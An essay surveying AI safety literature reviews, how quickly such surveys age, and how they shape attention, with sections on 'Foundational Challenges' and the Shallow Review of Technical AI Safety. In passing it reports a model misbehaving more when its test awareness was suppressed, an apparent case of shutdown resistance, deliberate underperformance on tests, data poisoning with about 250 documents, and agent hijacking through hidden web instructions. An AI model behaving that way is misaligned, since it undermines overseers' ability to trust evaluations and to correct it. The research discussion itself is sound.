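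The sociotechnical category begins with the question of whose values a model should have. In most of the paper, Anwar and colleagues call a system aligned if it tries to do what its developer intends, but they drop that assumption here. Developers commonly aim for models that are helpful, harmless and honest, but these aims can conflict and people disagree about what they mean. One study found that models' answers to psychological tasks most resembled those of people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Another found that GPT-3 leaned towards dominant American values on disputed subjects such as gun control.

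The most interesting argument in "Foundational Challenges" extends the idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea wins because it suits the available machines. Developers may likewise encode whichever values are easiest to encode. Honesty is harder to measure than helpfulness or harmlessness, so in practice it gets less attention. Companies also train models on people's choices between two answers, and the paper suggests that convenience is a large part of the reason. The 13 questions include how to settle conflicts between values, how to tell whether a model understands a value or only mimics it, and whether "value alignment" is the right way to describe the problem.

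### Six questions checked

The claim check covers the first question under the first and last challenge in each category. Questions can't be true or false, so the marks are "answered", "still open" and "no longer well posed". A question is no longer well posed if later events have made one of its assumptions false.

| Category | Question, in paraphrase | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | Can the existing theories of in-context learning explain all its forms? | Still open |
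| Scientific understanding | Which measures of safety and performance reflect real use, and do Elo ratings work for safety? | Still open |
| Development and deployment | How can developers get better at detecting harmful training data? | Still open, with a partial answer |
| Development and deployment | Can fine-tuning stand in for pretraining in studies of poisoning, and which defences might work? | First half no longer well posed |
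| Sociotechnical | What justifies choosing one set of values over another? | Still open |
| Sociotechnical | How should governance adapt to the speed of progress and to gaps in understanding? | Still open |

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. One family of theories explains it as matching the prompt to patterns stored during training. Another holds that training produces a learning algorithm inside the network, which then runs on the prompt. The evidence that this question is still open is indirect. The DeepMind team judged that complete understanding of networks remains far off, but that judgement was not about this question in particular.

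Elo ratings rank models by how often human judges prefer their answers. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the question about metrics harder, because the model behaved worse once researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. Any score based on test answers, including an Elo rating, can be misleading if the model can recognise a test. The 2024 question is only about whether metrics represent real use. Anwar and colleagues come closer in another challenge, where they ask how to find failures that a model's training has taught it to hide.

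Stephen Casper and Tomasz Korbak, who both contributed to the paper, later helped to answer part of its question about harmful data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of several medium-sized models. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge and resisted long attempts to train it back in, although they could still use such information when a prompt supplied it. Filtering therefore works for a subject that software can recognise. The result does little to address two problems that worried Anwar and colleagues more: text whose harm depends on context, and filters that remove writing by and about marginalised groups.

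The question about poisoning was based on the assumption that experiments on pretraining cost too much. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment, on models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team, which included Javier Rando, a major contributor to the 2024 paper, had support from Anthropic and a British government institute, so a student with a small budget may still want a cheap substitute. The half of the question about defences is still open.

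Experiments alone can't settle the question about values, and researchers have not settled it by argument. Jha and colleagues found in 2026 that researchers still use "AI alignment" for three aims that can conflict.

The European Union has adopted one approach to governance without showing that it is the right one. Since August 2025, its AI Act has presumed that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can change that figure.

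The check can't show much about how well the questions were chosen. The first question under a challenge tends to be the broadest, and one that begins "How can we improve" may never be settled. Events overtook only the narrow question about poisoning.

### Reasoning models and agents as tests of the categories

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, six days after the authors revised their paper and five days before the publication date in the journal record. Reasoning models learn to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

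"Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models" lists the poor understanding of how language models reason as one of its challenges. Its discussion includes theoretical results that explain why intermediate steps matter. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can't reliably work out in a single pass whether a path connects two points in a graph. With enough intermediate steps, it can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

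The paper's main question about the future of reasoning was whether it would keep improving as models gained parameters or level off, and it sketches a curve for each possibility. Neither curve shows the effect of using more computation on each answer, which is partly how reasoning models improved.

"Foundational Challenges" covers the safety side of the subject in another category, interpretability tools. The questions there are whether a model's written reasoning faithfully shows how it reached its answer, and whether supervising that reasoning in training makes it more or less faithful. A newcomer who wants to catch bad behaviour by reading models' reasoning, one of the first methods the DeepMind team now tries, has to combine the challenges from both categories.

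Agents are harder to fit into the paper's categories. Anwar and colleagues wrote that language models were "chiefly being used in search and chat applications", which is now one of the most dated statements in the paper, since companies sell agents that write and run code and browse the web. The paper puts agents under scientific understanding, but attacks that hijack them through instructions hidden in a web page fall under development and deployment, and accountability for the harm they cause falls under governance.

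The finer divisions have done better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's apparent resistance to shutdown is an example. "Foundational Challenges" discusses self-preservation as a result of goal-directedness, but the model was actually confused between instructions, which is much closer to the paper's problem of underspecified goals. A reader of the 2024 paper would have found both explanations in neighbouring sections.

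### What the framing leaves out

Anwar and colleagues limited the paper to language models because research interest and commercial use had concentrated there. They list exclusions such as image generators, models for biology, recommender systems and robots that learn. They also leave out systems whose safety could be proved mathematically and most theoretical work on what it means to be an agent.

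A second limit, which affects newcomers more, is that "Foundational Challenges" concentrates on challenges that are close at hand and "relatively undisputed" and refers readers elsewhere for speculative ones. It covers deception, power-seeking and oversight, but mainly as problems with current systems and their near successors. Of the three meanings of alignment that Jha and colleagues separate, it gives the least room to avoiding a takeover by systems more capable than people. Researchers who regard takeover as the central danger will find much of their subject set aside as too uncertain, although that uncertainty is part of why they study it.

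The paper defines a safe system as one unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm and notes that this leaves out intentional harm, yet one of its 18 challenges is entirely about malicious use. It asks whose intentions a model ought to serve only after presenting 13 challenges. It acknowledges that a separate sociotechnical category makes the paper easier to navigate but hides how much the technical challenges involve social questions. It also acknowledges that its discussion of governance leans towards the United States, Europe and China.

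### A map drawn from goals

*AI Alignment*, by Ji and colleagues, divides a similar field using four principles: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). Roughly, an aligned system should behave well in unfamiliar conditions, people should be able to understand, direct and correct it, and it should respect human values. These principles describe properties of a finished system, while the categories of Anwar and colleagues describe the knowledge, methods and social arrangements that people still lack.

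Ji and colleagues organise their chapters by four areas of work rather than by the four principles: learning from feedback, learning under distribution shift (when conditions differ from those in training), assurance and governance. They stress that each area can serve several principles. Later papers tend to lose this distinction between principles and areas of work. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) describes the principles as a classification of research problems, and *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) treats them as objectives against which to discuss its own proposal. A four-letter acronym is easier to remember and reuse than a list of 18 challenges.

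| Topic | Anwar and colleagues | *AI Alignment* |
|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralisation | A brief mention under agents | One of the two main ways alignment fails |
| Scalable oversight | The last topic under evaluation | Part of training, under learning from feedback |
| Job losses | Part of a challenge with 15 questions | No obvious place among the four principles |

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal, which can happen even if the reward in training was correct. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to run to the end of each level and often ignored the coin when researchers moved it elsewhere. A reader of Anwar and colleagues could easily miss this topic. Ji and colleagues begin by asking why misalignment arises, so they cover it fully alongside reward hacking, in which a system exploits the gap between what its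 trainers measure and what they want.

Scalable oversight covers ways of supervising work that people can't judge unaided. The two surveys' approaches to it lead to different research projects, because *AI Alignment* treats it as a way to produce good feedback for training, while Anwar and colleagues ask whether anyone can trust the resulting evaluations.

Alignment goals for a single system do not cover job losses, because a model can do exactly what an employer wants and still put people out of work. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment does not account for every risk from AI. For a newcomer interested in the economic effects, "Foundational Challenges" is much more useful, since it includes questions about retraining, market concentration and poorer countries.

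The two surveys share an author, Zhaowei Zhang of Peking University, so they are not fully independent. Ji and colleagues promise on their first page to keep updating their survey, and by 27 February 2024, about four months after the first posting, they had reached a fourth version. They also run a website with tutorials and reading lists. Anwar and colleagues instead tried to make their text last by including problems they expected more capable models to bring. They warn that progress may solve some of the challenges they list by accident and make others more serious.

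### The argument over large author lists

With 42 authors, the paper can cover subjects that two people could not cover well. Anton Korinek, a major contributor, is an economist, and the paper has detailed questions about wages and monopoly. Lilian Edwards, an adviser, is a professor of law. Specialists can also correct errors in passages about their own work. Rando and Florian Tramèr, another adviser, ran one of the main experiments behind the poisoning section, so its account of that experiment is probably accurate. But specialists also help judge how much their own results matter.

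Having many readers also doesn't guarantee that someone checks everything. The project's website misspells Gabriel Recchia's surname as "Rachet" in its author list and in the citation it provides for copying.

A more serious worry is that the paper's neutral positions may be compromises that hide disagreement. Anwar and colleagues discuss the proposal to pause AI development, report several criticisms of it, and conclude that it remains unclear whether governments should try to slow progress at all. Bengio, a co-author, had signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause. The passage doesn't show how many of his co-authors agreed with him, or whether any of them actually held the neutral view. Similarly, Anwar and colleagues say they gave priority to challenges that are unambiguous, ready for research and highly relevant to current and forthcoming models, but this also removes much of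 what 42 people would have argued about.

It is also unclear who is responsible for which sections. The marks in the author list show how much people contributed but not where, and more than a third of the authors are advisers. A name like Bengio's adds to a paper's credibility, but readers can't tell how closely an adviser read the sections they care about. The open-problems review of interpretability at least identifies the person who reconciled its contributors' views.

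A student can judge whether a problem is worth a dissertation without knowing who proposed it. But the paper also makes many statements that evidence is lacking or that a topic is under-researched, and these make its questions look worth pursuing. A newcomer can't easily check these statements, so it would help to know which of the 42 authors had looked into each one.

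## What large studies show about how reviews age and where they direct attention

A dozen statements from three AI safety surveys are too few to show how quickly surveys in general go out of date. Medical researchers have measured this for a hundred reviews, and sociologists have used millions of papers to trace what happens to research after a review covers it. Hardly any of this evidence comes from AI safety. Its general lessons about ageing still apply there fairly well, but its specific figures don't.

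### How long medical reviews last

In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Shojania and colleagues followed 100 systematic reviews published between 1995 and 2005. Each review evaluated a drug, class of drugs, device or procedure, used only randomised or nearly randomised trials, and combined their results into a single estimate. The median review covered 13 studies and 2,663 participants. All 100 came from ACP Journal Club, a digest that selects sound clinical research for doctors, so the results describe better-than-average reviews.

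The team looked for the first signal that a review needed updating, using the criteria in *Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007). To find quantitative signals, they combined the results of new trials with the review's original estimate. A signal occurred if a main outcome or any death outcome gained or lost statistical significance, or if the size of the effect changed by at least half. For example, a change from a 30 per cent reduction in deaths to a 10 per cent reduction would count. The team ignored trivial changes, such as a p-value moving from 0.041 to 0.059.

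To find qualitative signals, the team compared the wording of the review's conclusion with that of later meta-analyses, treatment guidelines, textbooks and major trials, and placed each conclusion on a five-point scale from "definitely effective" to "definitely ineffective". A move of two points counted as an opposite finding, and a move of one point as a major change. New evidence of harm, a clearly better treatment or an important new caveat also counted as signals. The scale puts "promising", "likely" and "possibly" in the same category so that differences in writing style don't look like changes in the evidence.

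A signal appeared for 57 per cent of the reviews. The median time before one appeared was 5.5 years (95 per cent confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6 years). The team estimated this with survival analysis, a method from studies of how long patients live, which allows for reviews that could be followed for only a short time. Seven per cent of the reviews already had a signal on the day they were published.

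Other writers quote these results in different ways, mainly because the paper gives two sets of figures with different starting points.

| Starting point | Signal within 1 year | Signal within 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 15% | 23% |
| End of the literature search | 4% | 11% |

The first row is worse because part of a review's useful life has passed before anyone can read it. Readers who know the literature cut-off can use the second row, but those who have only the publication date should use the first.

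At any given time, reviews of cardiovascular topics were 2.7 times as likely as others to get a signal that they needed updating, and reviews whose original studies disagreed with each other were 2.15 times as likely. Both estimates have wide confidence intervals, the second running from 1.12 to 4.11. The team also judged the need for updating without help from specialists in each subject, who might have dismissed some signals or noticed others.

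### When the question itself dates

Shojania's team asked whether a review's answer had changed, but a review can also stop being useful because people no longer need its question answered. *Maintaining relevance in HIV systematic reviews* (Eshun-Wilson, Jaffer and colleagues, 2019) looked for this second problem in reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. It appraised all 109 HIV reviews that Cochrane published between 2000 and 2016, along with 39 protocols, which are published plans for unfinished reviews.

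Of the 148 documents, 129 (87 per cent) were judged not to merit an update or completion. Not all of these were obsolete, since some were already up to date and others had badly framed questions. The more useful figure is the 89 documents (60 per cent) whose question or approach was outdated.

Even that figure combines successes with failures. Trials had already answered whether one standard combination of three HIV drugs works as a first treatment, so a review of it needed no further updates. A review of herpes-suppressing drugs as a way to prevent HIV could have been updated with new trials, but doctors had stopped considering that use, so an update would have helped almost nobody. The team expected dated questions in the older reviews but also found them in recent ones. Slow work made the problem worse, since 30 of the 39 protocols had been public for more than two years.

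*When and how to update systematic reviews* (Garner, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016), which drew on Cochrane's experience, advises editors to ask whether a review still addresses a current question before they look for new studies. Paul Garner is also the last author of the HIV evaluation, so the two papers are not independent. Whether a question is current depends on what people still have to decide, as two of the paper's examples show. Trials have shown fairly conclusively that vitamin C does little to prevent colds, but the question is still current because the public keeps asking it. A 2001 review of a new formula for rehydration salts led the World Health Organization to recommend it worldwide, and after that the question was closed.

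In Fok and colleagues' terms, Shojania's signals measure how a review's evidence ages, while the HIV study comes closer to measuring how its interpretation ages. The interpretation is also what aged in Bereska and Gavves's review of interpretability.

### The age of references in AI reviews

There is less evidence on reviews of AI research. *Review articles as windows into Knowledge accumulation* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,315 review articles, up to the end of 2023, from the AI category of Web of Science, a large commercial index of journals. It sorts them into reviews of tasks such as classification, technologies such as neural networks for images, and applications such as medical imaging.

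In all three groups, more than half of the references were no more than five years old when the review appeared (57.5 per cent for applications, 53.1 per cent for technologies and 52.1 per cent for tasks). References were most often two or three years old. The number of reviews in the journals also grew very fast, with application reviews rising from about 6 a year before 2019 to about 98 a year after it.

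These figures measure what goes into a review, not how long its conclusions last. A review can stay correct for a decade or be wrong within a month, whatever the age of its references. The figures can, however, help readers estimate an unstated cut-off from a reference list. The most recent year supplied only 9 to 13 per cent of references in these reviews, and in the task and technology groups it supplied fewer than either of the two years before it. Some decline in the latest years is therefore normal, and a sharp drop is a better sign of the cut-off.

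For each year, Peng and colleagues also tracked the references that no earlier review in their collection had cited. Most of these were more than a year old. Reviewers may keep finding older work that previous reviewers missed, as Barez and colleagues did in interpretability, or the later reviews may have covered new topics, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What happens to papers after a review cites them

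McMahan and McFarland (2021), in *Creative Destruction*, found that a review usually draws attention away from the papers it discusses.

To separate reviews from ordinary articles, which also summarise earlier work, they counted only articles in the Annual Reviews journals, whose editors invite recognised experts to sum up a subject. They then took the 50 journals that each Annual Reviews title cited most, and collected every article those journals had published from 1990 to 2016. This gave about 5.9 million articles in 1,155 journals. Annual Reviews articles had cited about 509,000 of the articles at least once.

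A simple comparison of citations before and after a review would mislead, because most papers collect few citations and their yearly count tends to peak around the fifth year. A paper may lose citations after a review only because it is getting old. McMahan and McFarland therefore fitted a statistical model that gives each article its own curve of expected citations over time. In simplified form:

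log(expected citations in a year) = the article's own curve + *β* × log₂(1 + reviews so far) + controls

The model includes the number of reviews with a one-year lag. Its controls include the journal's standing, the article's length and its number of references. It also controls for how often an article appeared in reference lists alongside reviewed work without being reviewed itself, in case reviewers tend to pick a particular kind of paper. The model leaves out citations from the Annual Reviews articles. The study fitted the model to 5 per cent samples because using all the data would have taken too much computation, and different samples gave nearly the same results.

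The estimate of *β* was −0.119. After a first review the logarithm equals 1, so expected citations in each later year are multiplied by e^(−0.119), or about 0.89, a loss of 11 per cent. McMahan and McFarland put the loss after a third review at about 30 per cent, which matches three successive losses of 11 per cent. But on the logarithmic scale they describe, the logarithm after three reviews is only 2, and the loss would be about 21 per cent. Citations fall either way, but the 30 per cent figure needs some caution.

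The same paper also gives a median loss of 38 per cent per review, which is a better guide than the 11 per cent figure to what happens to papers that a review cites. The 38 per cent is the median predicted effect for articles that did get a review citation, with their individual features included. A simpler version of the model, in which the effect varies only between journals, gives a loss of roughly a third. The 11 per cent applies to a notional average article, before the model takes account of its subject. Most articles in the sample were never cited in an Annual Reviews article, so they contain no information about the effect of a review, and McMahan and McFarland note that they may pull the estimate towards zero.

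Still, outcomes vary greatly around the median. About 30 per cent of reviewed papers can expect at least a small gain in citations, and about one in eight of those, or roughly 4 per cent of all reviewed papers, can expect their citations to more than double.

Later authors often cite a review instead of the papers it covers, so the findings of a paper that loses citations may still reach people through the review. But anyone who uses citations to decide what to read will see that paper less often.

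### How a few papers become the centre of a topic

To find out which papers gain, McMahan and McFarland looked at co-citation, when a later paper cites two earlier ones together. For each review, they drew a network of the papers it cites, linked those that were co-cited, and compared the seven years before the review with the seven years after.

Before a review, the papers typically formed several tight clusters, each written by specialists working on related questions, with few links between clusters. Afterwards, the old clusters loosened and more of the links ran through a few hubs. Papers that were already central and connected different clusters were the most likely to become hubs. After a 1996 review of insect populations, for example, research on geography and evolution became tied to newer work on genetic markers.

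Subjects that attract reviews may be changing in this way anyway. To allow for this, McMahan and McFarland matched about 6,500 Annual Reviews articles with similar articles published elsewhere. The changes remained but were modest. The average distance between papers in the network fell by 0.11 standard deviations more than in the matched cases, and clustering fell by 0.07 more. Clustering had fallen by 0.21 in the unmatched comparison, so much of that fall would probably have occurred without a review. A paper in the top 5 per cent for centrality that also linked clusters unusually well would gain only slightly more than a tenth of a standard deviation in centrality.

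Dropping every later paper that cited the review barely changed the results. The researchers take this as a sign that reviews shape a subject even for people who don't cite them. It could equally mean that the subject was already heading that way and the reviewer described it well.

Reviewers cited their own work unusually often, but this didn't give their papers any detectable extra rise in centrality. However, McMahan writes in a blog post about the study that another reviewer might have picked different central papers, and that such choices could reinforce existing barriers in science, such as those based on gender or race.

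### Large fields and a fixed canon

When there are more papers than anyone can read, researchers can turn to reviews or keep citing the papers everybody already knows. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for the second habit in 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 across 241 Web of Science subjects.

One study compared each subject's 50 most-cited papers in one year with its list from the following year. In subjects with 1,000 new papers a year, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.25, so the list changed a great deal. In subjects with 100,000, it was 0.74. Citations also became more concentrated as subjects grew, for example in electrical and electronic engineering.

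| New papers a year | Citations going to the top 1% of papers | Citations going to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

Chu and Evans offer two explanations. Overloaded readers understand a new paper mainly by relating it to famous ones, which pushes authors to write papers that fit with those. And when too many new ideas arrive together, they get in each other's way, so none spreads gradually through the whole field. For papers published in 1980 that ever reached the top 0.1 per cent, the predicted median time to get there was nine years in a subject with 1,000 papers a year. In a subject with 100,000, it was less than a year, which is too fast for a gradual spread.

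Age is a competing explanation, since older fields tend to be both larger and more settled. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compare years within the same subject and control for time. A tenfold increase in papers then raises the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Going from 1,000 papers to 100,000, or two such increases, would explain 0.18 of the total difference of 0.49. Size seems to matter, but probably less than the headline figures suggest.

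A field can also advance while its most-cited papers stay the same. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, a 1976 method for measuring protein, had held that place every year since 1982, and Chu and Evans accept that the field has progressed in that time. They did not study review articles, so any link between reviews and a fixed canon is an inference. It is plausible, because newcomers who take their references from the same few surveys as everybody else will help keep the same papers the most cited.

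### Which findings carry over to AI safety

The 5.5-year median does not apply to AI safety surveys, because it describes pooled estimates from drug and device trials, and these surveys rarely have a pooled estimate that could change. AI safety surveys probably age faster, since trials take years while a laboratory can test a method on a new model in weeks. Bereska and Gavves posted their review of mechanistic interpretability in April 2024, and one of the leading teams in that field abandoned its central goal 20 months later. This example was chosen because it aged badly, so it is not evidence of how quickly the typical survey ages.

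The five-point scale might work if adapted. Bereska and Gavves presented sparse autoencoders as promising. A coder reading the DeepMind team's later comparisons might downgrade that to "uncertain", which would be a major change under the 2007 rules. Another coder might record only a caveat, because autoencoders still help when researchers don't know what they are looking for. Disagreements like this are one reason specialists would have to do the coding.

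Two conclusions about ageing do not depend on the medical numbers. A survey's age should be counted from its literature cut-off. Readers should check whether a question is still current before they check the facts under it, as the outdated question about poisoning in "Foundational Challenges" shows.

The findings about attention are harder to apply to AI safety surveys. Annual Reviews articles carry unusual authority because editors at a respected publisher choose who writes them. Most of the matched articles in the network comparison were reviews or broad statements about a field, so the comparison measures the additional effect of an Annual Reviews article over an ordinary review or overview. A survey that two researchers post as a preprint looks more like the matched articles. A paper with 42 authors and a famous adviser may be closer to an invited review, but that is only a guess.

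AI safety research also differs in where it appears. McMahan and McFarland counted citations between journals, so their method would not capture the attention that forum posts and laboratory reports receive or lose. Their model also predicts a larger loss for papers that mostly cite journal articles. If that pattern held in AI safety, where authors cite many preprints and conference papers, the loss would be smaller.

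Open-problems papers may take fewer citations away from the research they mention than ordinary reviews do. An author can cite an ordinary review in place of ten experiments because it reports their results, while an open-problems paper is more useful as support for the claim that something is still unsolved. Its main effect might be on what people work on next, which counting citations to older papers would not measure.

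The networks also contain only papers that a review cited, so they can't show what happens to the papers it left out. Saphra and Wiegreffe's main concern about popular guides to interpretability was their effect on omitted papers, and that effect may matter more to a newcomer than a drop in citations for papers the survey names.

Chu and Evans's results could apply to AI safety either as part of artificial intelligence or as a subject of its own. Artificial intelligence was already one of the ten largest subjects in their data, so a safety researcher who reads and cites across all of it works in a field where the canon changes slowly. AI safety by itself is much smaller, and small subjects had a lot of turnover, though they acknowledge that their method can't follow such small specialities. Their data also stop in 2014, before nearly all the research that AI safety surveys now cover.

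A survey's choice of central papers is a judgement that can affect what other people cite. Medical and sociological evidence supports this, but gives no reliable estimate of how large the effect is in AI safety.

### Studies that could test this

To measure how AI safety surveys age, researchers could adapt Shojania's design. They would list every survey posted over a few years, choose the statements to check by a rule fixed in advance, and have two specialists grade each statement against later work. Survival analysis would then estimate the median life from the cut-off, even if some surveys were still sound when the study ended. Thirty surveys would probably be enough to tell a typical life of two years from one of six, but not from one of three. The study should record changes in the evidence separately from questions that no longer mattered, because the HIV results suggest that the latter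 may be more common.

Citation counts used to measure attention would have to include preprints, forum posts and the company papers that OpenAlex omits. Researchers could pair each paper that a survey cites with a similar one that it leaves out, matched by topic, date and earlier citations, and follow both month by month. They could also compare papers cited in the first version of a survey preprint with papers added in the second, which start benefiting from the survey later. This comparison would also need matching, since authors may add papers because those papers are already becoming popular.

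Open-problems papers need a different measure. Researchers could check whether work on the questions in "Foundational Challenges" grew more after April 2024 than work on comparable questions the paper omitted. Someone who doesn't know which subjects have grown since then would have to choose the comparable questions.

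## An annual review by volunteers and small teams: the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety has appeared in three editions, in November 2023, December 2024 and December 2025. Each lists the field's current research agendas, meaning lines of work with shared methods or aims, which may span many papers and several organisations. Because the same people redo the survey each year, readers can compare editions to see how much the list has changed. About a sixth of the 2023 agendas had no successor in the 2024 list, and about a fifth of the 2024 agendas had none in 2025. The review is an excellent index for newcomers but a weak guide to whether any of the research works.

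### Who writes it and who pays

The series began as an unfunded side project. Gavin, who posts as technicalities, and his co-author Stag published *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) on LessWrong, a forum where much early AI safety work appeared. Gavin included an agenda if he had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it, and he guessed that the post still contained more than ten inaccurate claims. He also disclosed that he had worked with some of the groups he listed.

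*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) had five authors. Donors on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for grants, paid for it, with a top-up from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is a project of Arb Research, Gavin's organisation, with money from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. So only the 2023 edition was strictly volunteer work. Coefficient Giving also pays for some of the research listed, such as work on removing dangerous knowledge from models. This is a potential conflict of interest, though nothing in the entries suggests that it affected them.

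| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per entry | Not given | About 1 hour | About 2 hours |
| Links | About 200 | About 300 | About 800 |
| Agendas sorted by topic | 49 | 47 | 74 |
| Funding | None | Manifund donors, Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving |

The agenda counts come from the headings and leave out entries for whole organisations. The number of links nearly tripled in the last year, but the team estimates that the field grows by around 20 per cent a year, so most of the increase must come from searching harder.

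### How the 2025 edition came together

The 2025 edition covers 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. Few narrative surveys give their cut-off so plainly, and the team posted the review only weeks after that date.

In the introduction, the team says its search covered every arXiv paper on alignment, every post on the Alignment Forum (a site for alignment research linked to LessWrong) and a year's worth of Twitter. The methods section describes a narrower search. From arXiv, the team took papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, plus all papers by about 120 safety researchers. This search could easily miss an interpretability paper by someone outside that group if its title and abstract contained none of those phrases. The team also took every LessWrong post filed under AI, but its reading of Twitter was ad hoc.

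This produced more than 3,000 candidate links. A language model filtered them for relevance and suggested an agenda for each. The team found that the filter systematically left things out, so people reviewed a broader selection by hand and reclassified the papers. They then divided about 70 agendas among themselves. They also tried having a model derive new categories from the papers, but were unimpressed by the results. Ten friends in the field read the draft of about 80 pages, and the team asked another 50 researchers to look briefly at the parts they knew best.

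The methods section gives the number of included links as about 700, while the introduction gives 800. The outputs listed under all the headings total 826. Some papers appear under more than one heading, which may explain part of the difference.

The team publishes its code and all 3,300 candidate links. Anyone can therefore look up what it considered and rejected.

### One entry in two editions

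Weak-to-strong generalisation is the study of whether a weak model can usefully train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The 2024 edition has an entry on it, as does the 2025 website, under the title *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025).

| Field | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change (how the work is supposed to help) | Find techniques that supervise stronger models better than human feedback does, then track whether they fail as capabilities grow | The same, plus keeping stronger systems aligned by amplifying weak oversight and measuring where it breaks |
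| Target case | Optimistic | Average |
| General approach | Engineering | Engineering |
| Some names | Jan Leike, Collin Burns, Nora Belrose and five others | Joshua Engels, Nora Belrose, David D. Baek |
| Estimated full-time staff | 10 to 50 | 2 to 20 |
| Listed outputs | 5 | 4 |

The target case is the editors' guess at how hard alignment would have to be for the work to matter. It comes from a grid by the researcher Richard Ngo, who called the easiest case "average". The 2024 editors renamed it "optimistic", and the 2025 entries returned to "average", although the methods section still defines "optimistic". The change in the table is therefore only a change of label, and a reader who took "average" to mean medium difficulty would misread dozens of entries.

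Both staff estimates are guesses and their ranges overlap, so the apparent collapse may not be real. The estimate for "iterative alignment", the everyday work of training models to behave, fell from over 1,000 people to over 500 in the same year, and a real halving of that workforce would have been news. The figures can't show a trend, but they may help a newcomer tell a crowded agenda from a tiny one.

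Only Belrose appears in both lists of names. Engels and Baek wrote one of the outputs listed for 2025, so the names seem to come from that year's papers. This helps readers who want to email an active researcher, but it hides who developed the idea.

### How fast the map changes

Matching headings and descriptions gives a rough count of what happened to the 47 agendas of 2024.

| Outcome in the 2025 edition | Agendas | Example |
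|---|---|---|
| Kept its name, or nearly | 16 | Natural abstractions |
| New name, much the same description | 7 | "Sparse autoencoders" became "Sparse coding" |
| Absorbed into another entry | 14 | Two groups working on cooperation between AIs joined "Theory for aligning multiple AIs" |
| No obvious successor | 10 | Cyborgism, which trains people to do alignment research together with language models |

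Another reader might sort several of these agendas differently, mostly by moving them between the last two rows. An agenda with no successor hasn't necessarily been abandoned, since some work continues without its own heading.

Between the 2023 and 2024 editions, eight of 49 agendas disappeared, including imitation learning and the editing of model weights, and others merged. In 2023 a commenter pointed out that the list lacked an agenda for keeping untrusted models useful by surrounding them with filters and monitors, and the editors added it. Researchers at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, replied that it belonged to the same method as their own entry on testing such protections. The 2024 edition combined the two entries, and the 2025 edition split them again into "Control", with 22 outputs, and "Safeguards", with six.

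In 2023 Gavin wrote that the active agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field. He suspected that a couple of those active in 2023 would still be around in 2028. If a fifth disappear each year, about a third of the 2023 agendas would have a recognisable successor by then. Two yearly comparisons are weak evidence for this estimate, but they suggest slower turnover than he expected.

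Much of the apparent change is renaming. In 2024, 16 of the 47 headings included the name of a laboratory, company or research group. None of the 74 headings in 2025 did, because the team decided to sort work by type of solution and to make the list less "charisma-based". The entry for Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, was renamed "AI explanations of AIs" but kept nearly the same description. Someone who searched the 2025 list for the 2024 heading could wrongly conclude that the work had stopped.

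Some of the growth is real. The 2024 edition had three entries for evaluations, and the 2025 edition has 12, including self-replication and whether models deliberately underperform on tests. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely, has its own entry with 17 outputs. The editors describe it as a new agenda, and a survey whose search ended in 2024 would have no heading for it.

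The editors also changed the list's main division, which in 2024 was between understanding models and controlling them. The 2025 list is divided into black-box work, which studies a model from outside, and white-box work, which looks inside. The structure, one of the three layers that Fok and colleagues separate, thus became outdated within a year. The headings in Bereska and Gavves's interpretability review lasted longer, probably because they name broad kinds of method, while an agenda often depends on a few people and their current interests.

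The counts lag behind changes of opinion because papers reflect decisions that researchers made many months earlier. Sparse coding has 44 outputs, more than any other entry except red-teaming (attacking models to find their faults), which has 57. Pragmatic interpretability, the direction that Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, has three. Sparse coding had 17 outputs in the 2024 review, but its rise to 44 only matches the growth of the whole list.

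### What the framing favours

Arb Research defines AI safety as technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects, so the 2025 edition leaves out misuse, policy, strategy and security. "Foundational Challenges", by contrast, covers both misuse and governance. The Shallow Review's editors admit that they mostly capture work that is already easy to write papers about, although they try to include earlier-stage ideas.

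Each entry carries tags for the "orthodox" problems it might help with if it succeeded. The 13 problems come from a list that David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, published in August 2023 together with his hopes for solving them. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the review's website, calls them "noncanonical" and attributes them to one particular view of the field. It also counts the agendas for each problem:

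| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
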